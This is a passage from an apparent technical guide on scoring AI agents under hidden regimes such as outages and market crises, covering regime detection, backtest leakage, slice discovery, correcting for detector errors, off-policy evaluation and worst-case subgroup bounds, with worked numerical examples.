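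The opposite error, adding a regime just to hold outliers, is also common because real returns have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. A simple check is to compare a state's persistence, the chance that it continues the next day, with its share of days. If both are about 5%, being in the state today doesn't make it more likely tomorrow, so it is a collection of outliers. A distribution with fatter tails may remove the need for it. In Alswaidan and colleagues' study, a more flexible distribution explained more of the remaining error than extra regimes did.

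A model can't find a regime that is missing from its data, however many regimes it is set to look for. When Alswaidan and colleagues repeatedly fitted their model to earlier years and tested it on later ones, fewer than 10% of simulated histories passed in two test periods, the pandemic and the start of the 2022 interest rate rises. The other models they tried also failed. Across 30 individual shares, the worst failures were for companies that entered a new regime after the fitting period.

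A sensible way to score an agent is to start with the fewest regimes that separate conditions the agent might handle differently. The evaluator should then count the visits to each regime and check whether the agent's scores change much with one more regime and with one fewer.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

A backtest runs an agent on past data as if the data were arriving live, so the agent should see only filtered probabilities. Smoothed probabilities are more accurate, but they use information that nobody had at the time.

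In the example above, the filtered probability of a crisis on Monday evening was 68%. If Tuesday is quiet, with a rise of 0.5%, the smoothed probability for Monday falls to 46%. If the market instead drops another 4% on Tuesday, the smoothed probability rises to over 99%. An agent that receives Monday's smoothed probability on Monday evening therefore has a strong hint about Tuesday's crash, and will seem more skilled than it is when it sells in time.

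Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, points out that a filter still leaks future information if its parameters or the scaling of its signals came from the whole test period. A model fitted on data that include 2020 has already learned how volatile a pandemic crash is, so it will detect that crash faster than any model available in February 2020 could have. To prevent this, Lee refits the model using only data from before each test block. Even then, the data may contain later corrections, since official statistics often change after publication.

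Smoothed probabilities are still better for an evaluator who only wants to sort finished results into regimes, as long as neither the agent nor any rule for switching agents receives them. Some days will get the wrong label either way, which affects the scores.

### Checking regimes against outside evidence

A model will produce regimes from almost any record, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the model. Yıldız and colleagues compared their three states with the Financial Stress Index of the Office of Financial Research, a US government body, which combines 33 market variables. Across 5,018 days, the median value of the index was −2.38 in the bull state, −0.11 in the bear state and +4.89 in the crisis state. Volatility in the years used for fitting also increased across the three states, from 9.4% to 18.1% to 44.4%.

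That result is good, but the check is less independent than it looks because both the model and the index rely on market prices. The researchers therefore checked the part of the index that measures funding conditions, which their signals did not cover, and found the same order. Most of the 5,018 days came from the years used to fit the model. The later test period had only 97 crisis days, so there is less evidence that the crisis state works on new data.

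Even a close match between regimes and known crises can be weak evidence if ordinary dates would match too. Farzulla and Maksakov tested whether their stress index was unusually high around four crises, then repeated the test on arbitrary dates. About 60% of those dates also passed a test that only 5% should have passed, because the index changes slowly and stays high for weeks. They withdrew the result as evidence that the index detects crises. An evaluator can run the same check by shifting the crisis dates at random and counting how often the regimes still seem to match.

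For a service agent, the outside evidence could be incident reports, a supplier's status page or records of when staff took over. These are incomplete, as the San Francisco logs were, so a regime the model finds may be real even if no report matches it. But if the model misses most of the reported outages, its signals are probably wrong.

### Finding groups of failures without a time order

Many test suites consist of separate tasks in no particular order, so there is no persistence for an HMM to use. The closest equivalent is slice discovery, an automated search for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly.

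The problem became well known in medical imaging under the name hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reported performance gaps of up to 20% between groups that the test labels did not separate. One example was a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who didn't. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger. Because 80% of the positive cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected the easier, treated cases.

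The study used three methods to find such groups. In the first, experts list and label the groups in advance, which misses any group they don't think of. In the second, they look through the errors for patterns, which is how a radiologist noticed the drains. In the third, software clusters the examples automatically. Clustering worked well for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. It did not separate the known groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

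*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) improved on simple clustering. It uses a model trained on both images and text to convert images and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. It then clusters images that are alike in content and in the tested model's errors, and describes each cluster with the closest phrase. In 1,235 tests with known weak groups, Domino found the right group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

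An evaluator who searches through errors will also find groups that arise only by chance. Suppose an agent fails 10% of 1,000 tasks at random, and the evaluator divides the tasks into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group has a failure rate of 25% or more. The evaluator could probably also find something that the tasks in that group have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of images from Domino, a rival program called PlaneSpot, and a random selection of errors. The students described where they thought an image-recognition model was weak, and the researchers checked 136 of the 180 descriptions on a wider sample of matching images. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those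 images was at least 20 percentage points below its average.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| **Domino** | 73% |
| **PlaneSpot** | 49% |
| **Random errors** | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a set were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for the two programs overall. This is probably because the programs pick out errors. They may show many photos of trains in snow that the model missed and leave out the ones it recognised. The three students who looked at each set all gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets.

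In a later test with more favourable results, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and skin lesions without giving it the correct diagnoses. On the X-rays, it consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Grouping by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal such low accuracy.

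In their most extreme result, the classifier was only 5% accurate on a group of 738 skin lesions. Just 17 of those lesions were malignant, so it must have called roughly 95% of the harmless ones malignant. The program groups images partly by the classifier's own predictions, so it may simply have collected false alarms. Defining a crisis by an agent's worst days is circular in the same way. A group found this way becomes useful once someone can describe it without mentioning the model's output, for example as "large, dark lesions", and then confirm the weakness on new images that fit the description.

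For a tool-using agent, an evaluator could cluster the text of its tasks, write a plain description of each weak group, and collect or write new tasks that match. If the description is right, the agent should fail the new tasks more often too. If the original tasks have timestamps, checking when the failures happened can also help. When a group's failures all fall within two days in March, the type of task may not be the cause, and the tools' error logs for those days could show an outage.

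## Scoring an agent when regime labels are uncertain

A fitted model gives each task a probability of belonging to a crisis, and that probability is rarely 0 or 1. An evaluator can assign every task to its likeliest regime, or let each task count towards every regime in proportion to its probability. Counting in proportion gives the probability-weighted score:

score in regime r = Σ (probability of r × outcome) / Σ (probability of r),

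where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take four tasks:

| Task | Probability of crisis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9 | Failure |
| **2** | 0.6 | Success |
| **3** | 0.4 | Failure |
| **4** | 0.1 | Success |

If each task is assigned to its most likely regime, tasks 1 and 2 count as crisis tasks and the agent's crisis score is 50%. The weighted score is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2.0, or 35%. Which score is more accurate depends on why the agent fails.

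### When weighting helps

People who check lenders for racial bias have the same problem. US credit card companies are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposed the weighted score for such checks and worked out when that score is biased.

One of their lending examples also applies to an agent. Suppose a log has 100 crisis tasks and 100 calm ones, and the agent's tools return errors in 70 of the crisis tasks and 30 of the calm ones. A task with tool errors then has a 70% probability of being a crisis task, and a task without them has a 30% probability. In the first row below, which uses the numbers from the lending example, the agent fails whenever its tools return errors. In the second row, the agent succeeds on 95% of calm tasks and 50% of crisis tasks, whether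 or not its tools return errors.

| What determines success | True gap between calm and crisis | Gap using likeliest regimes | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool errors only** | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| **The regime only** | 45 points | 18 points | 7 points |

In the first row, assigning tasks to their most likely regime puts every failure in the crisis and every success in the calm period, which greatly exaggerates the gap. Weighting gives exactly the right gap. In the second row, both methods mix calm tasks into the crisis score and crisis tasks into the calm score, which brings the two scores closer together. Weighting does worse here because every task counts towards both regimes.

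Chen and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data and correct probabilities, the bias of the weighted score is

−(average covariance between being in the regime and succeeding, among tasks with the same signals) / (regime share).

The bias is zero if the regime makes no further difference to success once the signals are known. Weighting therefore works best when the recorded signals include whatever makes the agent fail in a crisis. For Waymo's cars, the signals would need to include the length of the queue for remote help as well as the dark traffic lights.

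Real data can fall between the two rows. The researchers tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included the applicants' race, but used only the neighbourhood to estimate it. Assigning people to a group exaggerated the gaps in approval rates, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for assignment from 50% to 90% tended to increase the exaggeration, and it raised the share of unclassified applications from 6.5% to 63%.

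Both scores are worth reporting because a large difference between them shows that the result depends on the method. But the true score may lie outside their range, as the second row of the table shows. Better signals are a more reliable solution. In simulations, *Three-step estimation of latent Markov models with covariates* (2014) found that assigning people to hidden states understated how strongly the states were related to other variables, but this bias became negligible as the number of recorded responses grew.

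### How missed crises raise the crisis score

Suppose crises make up 5% of an agent's tasks, and the agent succeeds on 95% of calm tasks and 50% of crisis tasks. Suppose also that a detector for crisis tasks wrongly flags 2% of the calm ones. The detector's recall is the share of true crisis tasks that it flags.

Recall can be very low. In the synthetic market that Alzahrani built, the recall of an HMM fell from 54% to 7% as extreme returns became more common. It may seem odd that more extreme crises were harder to detect. One possible reason is that the HMM used up a state on outliers. With those two recall figures, the results for 20,000 tasks would be:

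| | Recall of 54% | Recall of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis tasks flagged, out of 1,000** | 540 | 70 |
| **Calm tasks flagged, out of 19,000** | 380 | 380 |
| **Successes among flagged tasks** | 631 | 396 |
| **Measured crisis score** | 69% | 88% |
| **Measured calm score** | 94% | 93% |

At the lower recall, the agent appears to do almost as well in a crisis as in calm conditions, although it fails half its crisis tasks. The calm score hardly changes because there are so many calm tasks. A small gap between regimes is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust, unless the evaluator knows how well the detector works.

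### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows the recall and the false-alarm rate, two equations recover the true number of crisis successes. Let C be the number of successes in crisis tasks and K the number in calm tasks. At 54% recall, the detector flagged 631 of the 18,550 successes in the whole log, so

0.54 × C + 0.02 × K = 631

C + K = 18,550.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives C = (631 − 0.02 × 18,550) / 0.52 = 500 crisis successes. The same calculation for tasks gives (920 − 0.02 × 20,000) / 0.52 = 1,000 crisis tasks. The corrected crisis score is 500/1,000, or 50%.

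Both calculations divide by 0.52, the recall minus the false-alarm rate, so that number cancels out:

**crisis score = (flagged successes − f × all successes) / (flagged tasks − f × all tasks),**

where f is the false-alarm rate. The crisis score therefore doesn't depend on knowing the recall, although the crisis share and the calm score do. If the detector misses crisis tasks at random, it leaves a smaller sample with the same success rate. The false alarms are what contaminate the score.

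Low recall still makes the correction fragile, because few of the flagged tasks are real crisis tasks. If the evaluator thinks the false-alarm rate is 1.8% when it is really 2%, the corrected score is 53% with the better detector but 69% with the worse one. If the evaluator thinks it is 2.2%, the scores are 46% and −121%. The evaluator can tell that −121% is wrong because a score can't be negative, but has no such reason to doubt 69%.

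### Where the error rates come from

Evaluators can measure a detector's error rates by running it on simulated logs with planted regimes, where the true regime is known at every step. These rates may not carry over to real logs. In Alzahrani's study, recall fell by a factor of eight even within a single simulator.

Staff can also label a small sample by hand, using incident reports and other records. But estimating a 2% false-alarm rate this way takes many labels. If 8 of 400 calm tasks are false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 3.9%. Even with the better detector, the corrected crisis score could then be as high as 63% or below zero.

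Checking the flagged tasks is usually a better use of the same effort. In the example, staff who checked all 920 would confirm 540 as crisis tasks, and the agent's 50% score on those would need no correction. This may take less work than it sounds, because regimes last for a while and one decision can label a whole visit. But if the 540 tasks come from two crises, the sample still covers only two visits.

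The fitted model's probabilities can also be used to estimate its error rates. *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026), which studies whether students have mastered a skill, does this by adding up probabilities. In the four-task example, the crisis probabilities add up to 2.0, and the two flagged tasks account for 1.5, so the estimated recall is 75%. *A Comparison of Joint and Stepwise Dynamic Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) applies the same idea to several skills at once. *StepMix* (Morin, Legault and colleagues, 2023) provides a free Python package that makes this kind of correction for hidden groups, although its models do not include persistence over time.

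These estimates require nothing extra, but they are only as accurate as the model's crisis probabilities. If the model assigns low probabilities to real crisis tasks, the estimate of how many it missed will be too low, and the recall estimate will be too high.

### When detection errors depend on the agent's failures

The correction assumes that, within each regime, the agent does equally well on flagged and unflagged tasks. This assumption is often doubtful because the worst hours of a crisis are both the easiest to detect and the hardest for the agent.

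Suppose the better detector flags the 540 worst crisis tasks, on which the agent succeeds 30% of the time. It misses the 460 milder ones, on which the agent succeeds about 73% of the time, so the true crisis score is still 50%. The uncorrected score is now 57%, and the corrected score is 29%, so the correction triples the error. Checking the flagged tasks by hand gives a score of 30%, which is accurate for severe crises but not for crises in general.

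The evaluator needs some missed crisis tasks to find out whether this is happening. A random sample of unflagged tasks is inefficient, since only about 1 in 40 would be a crisis task. Looking at tasks near reported incidents should find more missed crisis tasks, even if the reports are incomplete.

### Regimes defined by failures

Detection errors depend most strongly on the agent's failures when the evaluator labels the agent's worst days a crisis. This can create a large false gap between crisis and normal scores. If an agent does 20 tasks a day for 100 days and fails 10% of them at random, it will typically score about 77% on its ten worst days and 91% on the rest.

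The same thing can happen less visibly when the evaluator includes the agent's success rate among the signals for an HMM. The HMM will pick out stretches with many failures, and the evaluator will then report that the agent fails more often in them. Morin and colleagues list avoiding this as a main advantage of fitting in steps, where the first step finds the hidden groups from other signals and the outcomes are added only afterwards.

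When failures are the only sign of a regime, the evaluator can use separate data to find the regime and to score the agent. For example, they can split each day's tasks at random into two halves, pick the worst days using one half, and score the agent on the other. In the example above, the agent would score about 90% on the second half of those days' tasks, showing that there was no real crisis. If the tools really had been down, the agent would have scored badly on the second half too.

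Splitting days by an agent's failures can show that something was wrong on those days, but not that the agent will fail the next time similar conditions occur. Scoring on separate data also makes comparisons fairer, because a second agent will tend to look better in a crisis defined by the first agent's failures, even when the two are equally good.

### Estimating a new agent's score from old logs

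The scores so far measure the agent that produced the logs. An operator usually also wants to know how a new version would have done in the same crises. Off-policy evaluation estimates this by reweighting the old agent's results. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Suppose a customer-service agent can either retry a failed request or pass it to a human. The old agent passes on 20% of requests and the new one would pass on 60%. Each request that the old agent passed on counts 0.60/0.20 = 3 times, and each retry counts 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 times. If human help works 90% of the time and retrying works 60% of the time, the old agent's success rate is 66% and the estimate for the new one is

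0.20 × 3 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 78%.

The method requires the old agent to have taken every action that the new one might take. It also needs the probability of each action, which operators should log because it may be hard to reconstruct later.

A hidden regime can reverse the result. Suppose that during an outage human staff are swamped, so that passing a request on works 20% of the time and retrying works 50% of the time. The old agent then succeeds on 44% of requests and the new one on 32%. The new agent would still score higher on a log that is mostly calm, even though it is worse in an outage.

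Reweighting can still give the right average for the logged mix of regimes if the old agent chose its actions using only recorded information. Methods that first fit a model of the environment are more prone to error. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) simulates a hidden regime with two states and notes that such a model would be wrong if it treated the latest observation as the environment's full state.

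### Splitting the logs by hidden state

Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, estimate a separate value for each hidden state. They label each round of the log with its likeliest state and apply the reweighting separately to the rounds that share a label. They also cap the weights at M so that a few rare actions don't dominate the estimate. One version of their method identifies the states with a hidden Markov model (HMM) in which each state has its own relationship between situations, actions and rewards. Another detects sudden changes in the average reward.

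They prove a limit on the error when the labels are imperfect. Expressed per round, and with high probability, the error in the total value is at most

M × (share of rounds with the wrong label) + M × √(2 ln(4/δ) / T),

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed chance that the second term is too small. With M = 3, T = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the second term is about 3 percentage points, and it shrinks as the log grows. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the first term is 6 points, and a longer log doesn't reduce it unless the labelling also improves. A single rare regime could fare much worse, because the same wrong labels could make up a large part of its data. The researchers proved that their change detector keeps the number of wrong labels small under certain conditions, but they had no such guarantee for the HMM.

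The HMM version did better in their experiments anyway. In a simulation with five actions and five hidden states, they trained one policy for each state and switched between them. The HMM version's average reward was 0.621, compared with 0.601 for the change detector and 0.550 for the best single policy. On data from Yahoo's news page, the HMM version got about 8% more clicks than the best single policy over the six days of the log, and about 6% more over the next four days. The clicks were simulated from the page's measured click rates, since the team couldn't rerun the original visits.

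These experiments are good evidence that hidden states can help an agent choose actions. They are much weaker evidence about evaluation, because Hong and colleagues measured how well the trained policies performed, not how close the estimated scores were to the true ones. Both versions also infer the states from the rewards. This does little harm when the policy is then tested on fresh rounds, but using the same log to report a score for each state would bring back the circularity problem.

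When a regime's dates are known, the calendar can replace the hidden labels. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates performance in a future season by reweighting past records from the same season, and uses a model to adjust for what the season doesn't explain. In simulations, its estimates were closer to the true values than those of older methods when seasons mattered, and about as accurate when the season had little effect on rewards. An unscheduled outage would be closer to the second case, because the calendar doesn't predict it.

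### When the agent changes its environment

Hong and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't affect the hidden state. This wouldn't hold for a fleet whose own requests overload the help desk. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the assumption with a method called OPEN, which doesn't use an HMM.

Their simplest example is a robot that can walk or run to finish a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's rewards for both. An evaluator who treats the wear as an outside event will recommend running every day, because running always earns more than walking on the same day.

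OPEN forecasts a new policy's performance in four steps:

1. Reweight each past episode to estimate what the new policy would have scored in it.
2. Reweight again for the effect on the next episode, because the old policy's actions caused the wear seen in the log.
3. Estimate how the score in one episode depends on the score in the episode before.
4. Apply that relationship repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

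Step 3 has a problem similar to uncertain regime labels. The estimated scores are noisy, and noise in the variable used for prediction makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If the noise has the same variance as the true scores, ordinary regression estimates only half the real effect. To correct for this, OPEN predicts each score from the previous one, which is uncorrelated with the current score's noise, and uses that prediction in place of the noisy score.

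Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on a car whose engine weakens with use, a diabetes simulator, a model of air ambulance dispatch and the robot. A method that ignored change became more biased as the environment changed faster. OPEN generally did better than both that method and one that allowed only for outside changes, but its estimates could still vary a lot when the environment changed quickly.

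The method also assumes that a policy's recent scores contain enough information to predict how its performance will change. Hidden regimes could easily violate this assumption. An agent might score 80% both on a busy afternoon and in the first hour of a blackout, then perform very differently in the hours that follow. OPEN can use several past scores instead of one, but this would help only if the earlier scores differed between the two situations. It also forecasts overall performance rather than a score for each regime.

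Long tasks are a further obstacle for evaluating language-model agents. Reweighting multiplies the ratios for all the actions in a task, so 20 actions that are each 1.5 times as likely under the new agent give a weight of about 3,300. A few logged tasks can then determine the whole estimate. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, avoid these weights by training a model of the environment on old logs and letting the new agent act in it step by step. They report accurate rankings of agents on several kinds of multi-step task. But their method deliberately keeps simulated observations close to the logged ones, so the simulation is unlikely to produce an outage if the logs contain none.

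## Bounding performance in regimes that cannot be found or have not occurred

Even the best model can't find a regime that leaves no trace in the recorded signals, or one that hasn't happened yet. An evaluator can still set some limits on what such a regime could do to the agent's performance, depending on what the log contains:

| What the log contains | What an evaluator can calculate | Main assumption |
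|---|---|---|
| **A regime that nobody can separate from the rest** | The failure rate on the worst group of a given size | Tasks in the group have something recorded in common |
| **Visits to a regime, all without a failure** | The highest failure rate per visit that fits the data | Future visits resemble past ones |
| **Visits to several kinds of regime** | The chance that the next visit is to a new kind | Visits are independent, and the kinds keep the same probabilities |
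| **Many tasks that came more or less close to failure** | How close the worst task in a much larger sample will come | New tasks come from the same mix |

### The worst group of a given size

Suppose an agent fails 40 of 1,000 logged tasks, and the log records how quickly its tools responded and how many requests were waiting for human help. With invented numbers, the failures might divide up like this:

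| Conditions | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal service** | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| **Slow tools** | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| **Slow tools and a long queue** | 40 | 16 | 40% |

An evaluator who suspects that a hidden crisis covers at least 5% of the tasks can look at the worst 50. These are the 40 tasks in the last row and any ten from the row above. At those rows' failure rates, they should contain 16 + 1 = 17 failures, or 34%. This is the worst-case subpopulation score, expressed as a failure rate. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* defines it as

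**W_α = inf over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)+] / α }**

- Z is the set of recorded variables that describe a task, here the speed of the tools and the length of the queue.
- μ(Z) is the expected loss on tasks with those values. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, it is the failure rate in the table.
- α is the smallest share of tasks that a group may have, here 5%.
- η is a cut-off, and "inf" means choosing the cut-off that gives the lowest result.
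- The plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, so only tasks with a failure rate above the cut-off contribute.
- E is the average over all tasks.

With a cut-off of 10%, only the last row contributes. Its failure rate is 30 points above the cut-off and it contains 4% of the tasks, so the formula gives 10% + 0.04 × 30% / 0.05 = 34%. A cut-off of 2% would give 42%, and a cut-off of 40% would give 40%. The best cut-off is always the failure rate at the edge of the worst group. Investors call this formula conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes.

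*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies this measure to the software that runs language-model agents. It notes that no group with a share of at least α can have a higher average than the tail average. It also calculates that, in the worst case, estimating the tail average takes about 1/α times as many independent observations as estimating the overall average, which is 20 times as many for the worst 5%.

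### Estimating the score and the certificate

A real log may record dozens of variables, so few tasks have exactly the same values. The evaluator can see whether each task failed, but not the failure rate μ(Z) for tasks like it. The researchers who developed the score therefore estimate it as follows:

1. Split the log into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a model that predicts the loss from Z, and find the cut-off that a share α of its predictions exceed.
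3. Apply the formula to the model's predictions for the part set aside.
4. In the predicted worst group, subtract the average predicted loss from the average actual loss, and add the difference to the result.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If the model predicts that 34% of the worst group will fail and 39% actually fail, step 4 adds 5 percentage points. With this correction, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for an ordinary average, even if the model's own error shrinks more slowly.

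The estimate is close to the actual failure rate on the tasks the prediction model picked as worst. If the model picks badly, the estimate will be too low, so a low estimate could just mean that the model predicts failures poorly. The researchers' own prediction model underestimated the most extreme losses of one image classifier.

Their proofs also assume independent observations, but tasks from the same crisis are not independent. An evaluator who can roughly date the visits should keep each one within a single part of the log. Otherwise, the prediction model could learn to recognise a particular crisis and then be tested on the rest of it.

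An operator may find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than a group size. The robustness certificate α* is the smallest share at which the worst-case score is still acceptable:

**α* = inf { α : W_α ≤ acceptable loss }**

If the operator in the example accepts a failure rate of 25%, α* is 8%, because the worst 80 tasks contain 16 + 4 = 20 expected failures. Any group that these variables can describe then has an acceptable failure rate if it makes up at least 8% of tasks. A smaller certificate is better because it covers rarer conditions. Crises make up 4.79% of days in Alzahrani's synthetic market, so a certificate of 8% would not cover them. The possible error in α* grows as the groups get smaller, and the researchers suspect that no method can avoid this.

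### Tests on patients and satellite images

The researchers first checked the estimator on simulated data in which 5% of cases followed the opposite rule to the rest. They estimated the average loss on the worst 30% using samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, and the estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the samples grew.

They then compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They based the group size of 5% on the smallest combination of race and age they wanted to protect, but the groups could depend on anything in the patients' records. For the worst 5%, the prediction error was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones at every group size, which is a good reason to choose it. But all four had serious weaknesses that the average error did not show.

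The most useful experiment tested whether the score predicts later performance. Several image classifiers labelled land use in satellite photos. The researchers calculated worst-case scores from photos taken up to 2013 and then looked at how the classifiers did on photos from 2016 to 2018. They compared older designs with versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and chose versions with about the same accuracy on the early photos. The loss in this table is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

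| Classifier | Average loss, early photos | Loss on worst 10%, early photos | Average loss, later photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP, version 1** | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| **ResNet-18** | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 |
| **CLIP, version 2** | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| **VGG-11** | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 |

Within each pair, the classifiers had nearly equal average losses on the early photos, but the one with the better worst-case score did better later. In the main experiment, which used three other designs, DenseNet IRM had the best average loss and CLIP had the best worst-case score. On later photos from Africa, where all the classifiers did worst, CLIP's loss was 3.08 and DenseNet IRM's was 4.46.

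This is encouraging, but all of these comparisons involve CLIP and the same collection of photos. Part of CLIP's advantage also came from being less confident when it was wrong. Its lead in accuracy was smaller, 38% against 31% on the African photos. The experiments support using the score to choose between models, but they don't show that it gives a reliable upper limit on losses in a new period.

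### Why groups need something in common

The score is informative only if the evaluator restricts which tasks can form a group. Without a restriction, the worst 5% of the 1,000 tasks would contain all 40 failures and ten successes, so its failure rate would be 80%. Any agent with the same 4% average failure rate would get that score, no matter how its failures were distributed, because the score is just 4% divided by 5%.

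Smaller groups make the problem worse. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out that every imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the worst group of some grouping, because all its mistakes can be put in one group. Good performance on every group therefore can't be guaranteed without any information about the groups.

Jain and colleagues avoid this by assuming that real groups are coherent. They look for test examples on which a model's predictions depend on unusual training examples, treat these as a hidden group, and remove the training data that hurts accuracy on that group. On a benchmark of bird photos with misleading backgrounds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.9% to 81.0% without group labels. The method requires access to the training data, which operators of commercial language models rarely have. The benchmarks on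 which it worked have hidden groups that share a strong feature, and a real regime may be less distinct.

Training a model to do well on every known group does not guarantee that it will do well on an unknown one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, consider a developer who trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst known group. They prove that there is always some group for which one of two things is true if the developer omits it. Either ordinary training would have met the goal equally well, or some model that meets the goal does worse on the omitted group than an ordinarily trained model would. The proof doesn't show that the model does worse on every omitted group.

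### Restricting groups by recorded variables

Describing groups by recorded variables lowered the worst-case failure rate in the example from 80% to 34%. The lower figure relies on the strong assumption that a hidden regime changes how often the recorded conditions occur but not how often the agent fails under each of them. If the 18 failures in normal service all came from 50 tasks during an unrecorded fault, the agent failed 36% of those tasks, which is more than the supposed worst case of 34%.

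Using more variables to define the groups allows more kinds of groups, which makes the score more pessimistic and the prediction model harder to train. In the satellite experiment, groups based only on region and year had milder worst cases than groups based on all the recorded details. Adding the correct land-use label made the scores much worse, because some land uses were much harder to recognise.

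For an agent, a sensible choice is a short list of conditions the evaluator has reason to worry about, such as tool delays, queue length and request type. The evaluator should settle on the list before looking at the failures. Including variables that record the agent's own errors would bring back the 80% figure.

### Restricting groups to stretches of time

A regime that nobody can describe may still show up as a run of failures. The evaluator can slide a window of 50 consecutive tasks through the log and record the highest failure rate. If the 40 failures are scattered at random, the worst window will usually contain five to seven of them, a rate of 10% to 14%. If they all occurred in one 50-task outage, the worst window will have a failure rate of 80%.

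To tell clustering from luck, the evaluator can shuffle the order of the tasks many times and find the worst window each time. If the real log's worst window is worse than those in 95% of the shuffled logs, the failures probably cluster. Unlike an ordinary error bar around that window's failure rate, this comparison accounts for the evaluator's search for the worst window.

The method assumes that the regime occupies an unbroken stretch of tasks about as long as the window. If an outage lasts 25 tasks with an 80% failure rate and the agent otherwise fails 2% of tasks, the worst 50-task window will have a failure rate of only 41%, so it helps to try several window lengths. If a fault in one supplier's tool affects only every tenth task, the evaluator should apply the window to the tasks that use that tool.

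The worst window is still only an upper limit for stretches of that length in this log, and the next crisis could be worse.

### Regimes visited without a failure

Sometimes an agent has been through a regime several times and never failed. Let p be the probability that it fails on any given visit, where a failure could be the loss of a contract or a fleet that has to stop. The probability of n clean visits in a row is (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability equal to 5%:

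**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Visits without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate per visit |
|---|---|
| **1** | 95% |
| **2** | 78% |
| **5** | 45% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **20** | 14% |
| **59** | 5% |

3/n is a good approximation for more than about 20 visits. In the synthetic market, where a crisis begins about every four years, 59 crises would take about 220 years.

An agent that fails on 78% of visits would still have a 5% chance of getting through two without a failure, so 78% is an upper limit, not a best guess. If an evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the estimated chance of failure on the next visit after n clean visits is 1/(n + 2). That is 25% after two visits and 8% after ten. With so few visits, the estimate depends heavily on the evaluator's starting belief, so the evaluator should state that belief.

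The upper limit on the failure rate is much lower when it is calculated from the number of tasks instead of the number of visits to the regime. If two crises contained 1,000 tasks and no failures, the limit is 0.3% per task. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't apply to failures caused by an overloaded help desk.

The calculation also assumes that the visits are alike and that the agent hasn't changed. If Waymo had counted its earlier, smaller outages as clean visits, the limit would have been low but a poor guide to the San Francisco blackout. If an operator replaces its model after the second crisis, the new model has no clean visits.

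### The chance that the next regime is new

A log can also help to estimate how likely the next visit is to be of a kind that has never occurred. This probability is the missing mass. Suppose a service has been through 12 disruptions:

| Kind of disruption | Visits |
|---|---|
| **Power cut** | 5 |
| **Failed software update** | 3 |
| **Storm** | 1 |
| **Flood** | 1 |
| **Strike** | 1 |
| **Cyberattack** | 1 |

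The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of visits. *Just Wing It* (2024) credits it to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good and to Alan Turing. Here it gives 4/12, so the chance that the next disruption is of a new kind is about one third.

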